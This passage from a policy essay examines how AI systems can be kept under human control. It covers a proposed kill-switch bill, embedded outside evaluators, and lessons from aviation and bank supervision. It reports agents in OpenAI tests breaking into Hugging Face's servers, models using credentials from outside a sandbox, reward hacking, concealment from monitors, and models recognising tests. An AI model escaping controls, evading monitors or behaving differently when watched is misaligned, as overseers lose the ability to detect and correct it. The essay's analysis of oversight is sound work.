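OpenAI already had a way to stop its agents. They were running on its computers, and it ended the tests once it understood what was happening. But it had no alarm that reached the right people. In late May, a team at the company had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise what this meant. Outside auditors might have found that weakness, so SB 1047's audits would probably have been more useful in this case than its off switch.

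### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would be covered if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than USD 100 million worth of computing power, at American cloud prices.
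- It offers that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least USD 500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security would have to review these definitions every year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system or disabling one of its abilities. The company would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

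- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least USD 100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of what it can do, intends or has done from those monitoring it;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

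The last item is very broad. A system that hacks its reward, as the boat did, is pursuing an unintended goal even when it does no harm. The bill limits the consequences of this breadth by requiring the government's response to be proportionate.

If such an incident has occurred, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to act, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but that request would not suspend the order. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The department would then verify that the company had obeyed, for example by inspecting its premises. This partly solves the usual problem of detecting violations, because it is much easier to check whether a service is running than whether a reviewer is paying attention.

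The maximum penalty is USD 2 million a day for most violations and USD 20 million a day for defying an order. If a company earns more than USD 20 million a day from a model, or about USD 7.3 billion a year, the fine would be smaller than the revenue it would lose by shutting the model down. The daily penalty alone would therefore be weakest against the most successful companies. They would still have other reasons to obey, since the attorney general could ask a court to intervene, and a company that ignored a court order would face far worse than a fine.

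### Whether the bill covers the incidents behind it

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two reasons to doubt this. The bill covers systems offered to third parties, but OpenAI's prototype was never offered to them. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, and the break-in began as a test.

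A lawyer could contest the second point. The bill excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached another company's servers. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing". Congress could settle this by specifying that the exclusion ends when a system affects outsiders.

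The revenue condition may leave another gap, because a new model has earned nothing in the previous year. Unless the department counts a company's successive models as one technology, the duty might not apply during a model's first months on sale, when people know least about how it behaves.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, and said in November that this "can be done". If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it, but it will have a better chance of getting a vote because House Democrats will control the chamber from January and have elected him to their leadership.

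### A hosted model

A shutdown duty works best on a model that runs only on its provider's computers. Anthropic's response to the American export controls of June 2026 showed that such a model can be shut off quickly. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

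The episode is good evidence that the switch exists and that a company will use it under legal pressure. But an order meant to affect some users affected all of them, because the company could not tell those users from the rest. The Kill Switch Act requires the ability to suspend particular accounts, which would help when the danger comes from a few customers, but not when it comes from the model itself.

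### A downloaded model

The developer of an open-weight model can stop its own service but not anyone else's copy. The Kill Switch Act would probably not apply to a developer that only publishes weights, because publishing weights is not obviously a "hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and a free download rarely earns USD 500 million. The Act could cover a large cloud company that earned enough from selling access to the same model. The department could order that company to stop, but its customers could then move to another host or run the model themselves.

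A proposal in the United Kingdom deals with data centres instead. A legal power to shut them down could stop a model whose developer is unknown, abroad or unwilling to help, as long as officials knew where it was running. But a data centre usually serves many customers, so shutting one down to stop a dangerous agent could also take down a bank's website and a city's emergency line. A useful version of the power would have to let the operator isolate particular machines. Neither approach would do much about a small model on a home computer.

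### An agent on which a hospital depends

Suppose an American hospital uses a hosted agent to check and schedule 600 medicine orders a day. The model behind the agent starts attacking computers elsewhere, and the government orders its provider to shut it down. The hospital's pharmacists then have to handle the orders by hand, which takes 50 hours a day at five minutes per order. Three pharmacists working eight hours each can handle only 288 of the 600.

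The switch has worked, but patients may go without their medicine. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill raises this kind of concern about continuity for organisations that rely on a model. The bill would partly address it by requiring the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The provider would also have to warn users of an order as far as practicable. But the bill would not require the hospital to keep a backup or enough staff to work without the agent.

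Dependence on the agent could also make the power harder to use. Officials who know that a shutdown may hurt patients will hesitate, and the provider can cite that risk when it appeals. If 1,000 hospitals rely on one model, the government may be unable to stop it responsibly, even though it has the legal authority to do so.

Hospitals can reduce this problem in advance. A hospital that works one shift a month without the agent will learn how many pharmacists it needs and whether they still remember the procedure. It can also decide what the agent should do when it halts. Article 14 refers to stopping in a "safe state", which for this agent might mean sending no new orders and leaving staff a complete list of the unfinished ones. Under the approach Baum and colleagues propose, the hospital would set these conditions before the agent starts work.

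### Whether the incidents are reassuring

People stopped both July incidents. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected the intruders and shut them out before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. In Britain, AISI ended every run within about an hour of the alert. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code exercised effective control in the full sense.

The response was quick, but detection was slower. Nobody was watching the British test as it ran, and the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days before AISI's general security monitoring raised the alert. OpenAI's alarm sounded on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in. In both cases the last protection was an outsider who had not agreed to take part in a test. AISI concedes that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance, which a more capable agent might defeat.

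OpenAI says that the system it had by late August for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company was already using such monitoring before the incident, but not on these tests. Leaving it off was a management failure and is comparatively easy to fix. However, the earlier version might have caught less, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Outsiders cannot fully check OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour independently, but Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and that their review covered only 18 days.

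Newer models have also behaved better. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had tested models in a deliberately weakened environment. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside that environment in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Newer Claude models also attacked less often when AISI replayed its own incident. These large improvements came within a few months and count against the idea that optimisation pressure must make each generation harder to control.

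However, the newer models' outputs also more often included statements that the situation was probably a test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better behaviour and some from better recognition of tests, and the published rates do not show how much comes from each. Records of how the models act in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test, would be more informative.

OpenAI has since adopted something like a shutdown duty of its own. It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, including models it does not plan to release. After a severe alert, the staff on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They do not have to prove first that the model is dangerous. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically,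 since its agents can act faster than the people watching them. No law requires any of this, and the company could change the rule if a competitor gets ahead.

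## Where human-control rules have held under commercial pressure, and why

EU law requires two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Airlines cannot opt out of this requirement, whereas OpenAI can drop its new rule on pausing tests at any time. The two-pilot rule has held even though airlines compete hard on price and pilots are expensive, so competition does not always wear down human control.

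### One pilot flying, one asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have tried to change the two-pilot rule. Very long flights carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns resting. The manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which could reduce the number of pilots on board. In an invented example, an airline that runs 50 long-haul flights a day and pays EUR 2,000 per flight for a third pilot would save EUR 36.5 million a year by doing without that pilot. Some flights might later have had a single pilot from take-off to landing.

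The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. The researchers interviewed people in the industry, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, describe several problems:

- A pilot who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. The experiments barred the woken pilot from making decisions for the first 15 minutes, but most participants found this hard to stick to.
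- If a pilot falls ill, a colleague in the next seat notices after about 90 seconds on average. Existing sensors are less reliable, especially when the pilot is only partly incapacitated.
- Nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions. One participant chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot came back.
- The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, while healthy pilots need the toilet a little more than every two hours.

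Some results favoured the manufacturers. Planned handovers raised no particular concerns, and crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut a rest period short. But few pilots took part, and in the fire test the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying the flights would be dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to make up for the missing pilot, so nobody could judge how well they would work. Because the manufacturers had to show that the change was safe, the missing information counted against them, whereas under New York City's hiring law missing information protects the employer.

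AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA turned to developing better cockpit technology for crews of two after a project that began in 2021. The regulator may reconsider smaller crews if that technology is shown to work.

The rule also had organised defenders. The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Safety Starts With 2* calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation". Pilots' unions are not neutral, because they have jobs to protect, but they understand the cockpit and will notice any attempt to weaken the rule. The people who review loan refusals seldom have a comparable group to speak for them.

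The two-pilot rule may not yet have faced the strongest commercial pressure. Rutten and colleagues expected little financial benefit from dropping it unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign of a plan to do so. The technology is also not ready. Crews have shrunk before when it was. Many airliners once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots, and the main American pilots' union fought to keep a third crew member. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets, and the flight engineer gradually disappeared. Flying has become much safer since then, for many reasons, so the decision does not look like a mistake. Aviation rules can evidently be relaxed to allow more automation, but the people who want the change have to convince a regulator first.

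### The Boeing 737 MAX

The same industry failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing responded the next year by updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The update included software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

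Both aircraft had two pilots, so the airlines had obeyed the crew rule. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had also promised Southwest Airlines USD 1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong reason to present the aircraft as familiar. On the second flight, the pilots knew about MCAS and cut power to its motor with a stop switch, but this did not make the aircraft safe because they could not move the tail surface back by hand. They later restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

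The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

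It is reasonable for the FAA to delegate checks to an aircraft's manufacturer, because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not hire enough people to check everything. The AI Act relies on providers of hiring software even more than the FAA relies on manufacturers, since these providers assess their own systems without anyone who represents a regulator.

### Five conditions

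The two-pilot rule has five advantages that help explain why it has lasted.

| Condition | Two-pilot rule | AI today |
|---|---|---|
| **Others can see compliance** | Yes, since the whole crew would notice a missing pilot | Rarely for human review, more often for a shutdown |
| **Few firms to regulate** | Yes, for large airlines and aircraft makers | Yes for leading developers, no for organisations that use AI |
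| **A licence to lose** | Yes, for both the airline and the aircraft design | Mostly no, though EU authorities can withdraw a system or recall a model |
| **Independent accident investigation** | Yes, by permanent public bodies | Generally no |
| **Rivals bound by the same rule** | Yes, since the approved design of a jet such as the A350 specifies two pilots | In the EU market once the delayed rules apply, but not worldwide |

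The MAX case met every condition except the first, that breaches are easy to see. Anyone on board can count the pilots, but the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds was in technical documents that Boeing's own staff were checking. The other conditions mattered only after two crashes, when they probably prevented a third. Regulators in China, Europe and the United States grounded the aircraft within three days of the second crash, investigators published what had gone wrong, and American airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months. Human review of AI decisions is more like the safety analysis than the crew rule, because it is hard to observe whether a reviewer is paying attention.

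Rules are harder to enforce when a regulator has many operators to watch, as the case of small private jets shows. For about 40 years, the FAA let some pilots fly older Cessna Citation jets alone under certain conditions. It withdrew this permission in September 2026, citing "widespread noncompliance", according to Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the permission covered roughly 1,250 aircraft. A private owner who flies alone has few witnesses, whereas an airline that broke its conditions would have to hide this from thousands of employees. The FAA could still respond by withdrawing its permission, but a regulator could not do the same to an employer using hiring software, because employers don't need permission to use it.

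Aviation investigators also have an independence that AI investigators lack. The US National Transportation Safety Board does not regulate airlines, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises Boeing. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only on terms OpenAI accepted.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to let outsiders observe their work from inside. The safety organisation Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

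In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR employee-like access. The six people have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides which passages fall into them.

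METR's earlier review of Anthropic's August risk report shows what this kind of access can add. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain and that its figures implied a factor of 1.97 on one measure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned this only because an outsider read both versions and could write about the difference.

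OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. Their terms vary:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
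- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. It can publish, subject to redactions, but may not report results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

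OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce confirms that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends and for any further access, though it can report publicly what OpenAI refused.

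The ban on publicly reporting findings about internal models is a serious limit, because the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could not tell the public. It would give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but outsiders would not know whether it had.

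### What bank examiners can do that METR cannot

Anthropic compares its arrangement with resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside the banks they supervise. American examiners have a legal right to examine all of a national bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. Regulators can fine a bank, order it to stop an unsafe practice, remove its executives or, in the worst cases, close it. The bank cannot make the examiners leave, and it pays for their supervision through compulsory fees.

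METR has no such powers. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose its access and no law would require the company to restore it, although the EU's AI Office could still demand access for its own evaluation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot assessment of four developers earlier in 2026, from which any of them could withdraw partway through for any reason. The main thing protecting evaluators' access is that a company that expelled them would probably face awkward questions. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce run for fixed periods, so OpenAI could also choose not to renew them.

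In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) considers METR too small and too close to the company to be a real check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But it takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. This is some evidence of independence, although a disagreement that would force Anthropic to delay a profitable model would be a harder test.

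Money could become a larger problem as the work grows. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least USD 1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. A consulting firm with that much at stake may hesitate to upset the developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled way of being funded and no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

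Unlike a bank examiner, METR can publish its conclusions, but it cannot make Anthropic act on them. Examiners' reports are confidential and a bank may not publish its own rating, so an examiner can force a bank to act but usually cannot tell the public why. A law could combine publication with enforcement by giving evaluators a right of access and a duty to publish, and by requiring a regulator to respond to their findings.

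Regulators do not always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix its problems.

Bank examiners have also had agreed measures for decades, such as how much capital a bank holds against its loans. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so talk of "auditing" is premature. If so, evaluators cannot yet certify that a model is safe, but they can still check simpler claims, such as whether a company's monitoring was on during a test. OpenAI's monitoring was off during the tests that led to the break-in.

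### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport security can measure screeners' attention directly. In a practice known as threat image projection, software adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray picture of a real bag. The software tells the screener that the weapon was fake if they report it, and alerts them if they miss it. Over time, managers learn how often each screener notices a threat.

Adding fake threats may also help people stay alert, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Someone overseeing an accurate AI system is similarly looking for errors that rarely appear.

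The hypothetical lender that spends EUR 6 million a year on oversight could do the same. Suppose this money pays for 100 reviewers who each read 40 loan files a day, and one file in 100 contains a planted error, such as an income with a missing digit. The lender would collect results from 200 planted errors in five working days, enough to show whether its reviewers catch roughly 40% or 80% of them. An inspector on a short visit would struggle to collect that many results.

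The lender would need 8,800 planted files in a year of 220 working days. Preparing them at EUR 20 each would cost EUR 176,000, and reading them would take about 1% of the reviewers' time, worth EUR 60,000. The total of EUR 236,000 is about 4% of the oversight budget. If the test showed that the reviewers were catching almost nothing, the lender would learn that most of the other EUR 5.8 million was being spent on nominal control.

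The test has several weaknesses. A reviewer who overturned every refusal would catch every planted error, so the lender would also have to check how often reviewers reverse correct decisions. The lender would need to remove the planted files before they affected a customer. A wrong decision about a job applicant is also much less clear than a gun in a suitcase, so the easiest errors to plant are obvious ones. Reviewers might become good at spotting missing digits and still overlook a system's bias against people with career breaks.

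Airport screeners have done badly against unfamiliar threats. In 2015 undercover US investigators reportedly got fake weapons and explosives past them in 67 of 70 attempts. Regularly planting errors therefore works best when outsiders also run occasional surprise tests. METR has stress-tested the monitors that OpenAI uses to watch its models, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another such test.

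### Slow aircraft and fast software

Aviation regulators had time that AI regulators may not have. A new airliner takes many years to develop, so EASA could study single-pilot cruising for four years without falling far behind the technology. By contrast, open-weight AI models catch up with the best commercial models within a few months. Some AI rules could still copy aviation's burden of proof, which keeps an existing rule in force until the company that wants to change it shows that the change is safe. But slow studies would then be expensive for companies and would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones.

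AI is also much easier to copy than an aircraft. A regulator that grounds the A350 knows where the planes are, but AI models can be downloaded. Controlling chips only partly makes up for this. AI accidents are harder to detect too. Investigators learn about every airliner crash, but an applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system may never suspect an error. Aviation became safe largely by learning from disasters, which is an unsuitable method for AI failures that people might be unable to reverse.

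These objections are strongest for developers and people who run models privately, and weaker for organisations that already need a licence. A bank can change its software overnight, but it can't move its branches, customers and banking licence out of a regulator's reach. The AI Act makes some use of this by normally making national financial supervisors responsible for checking high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services. Those supervisors already visit banks, and could ask a bank how many planted errors its reviewers caught. Most employers need no licence to hire people, so the applicant in 212th place would have to rely on an authority that may never have visited the employer.
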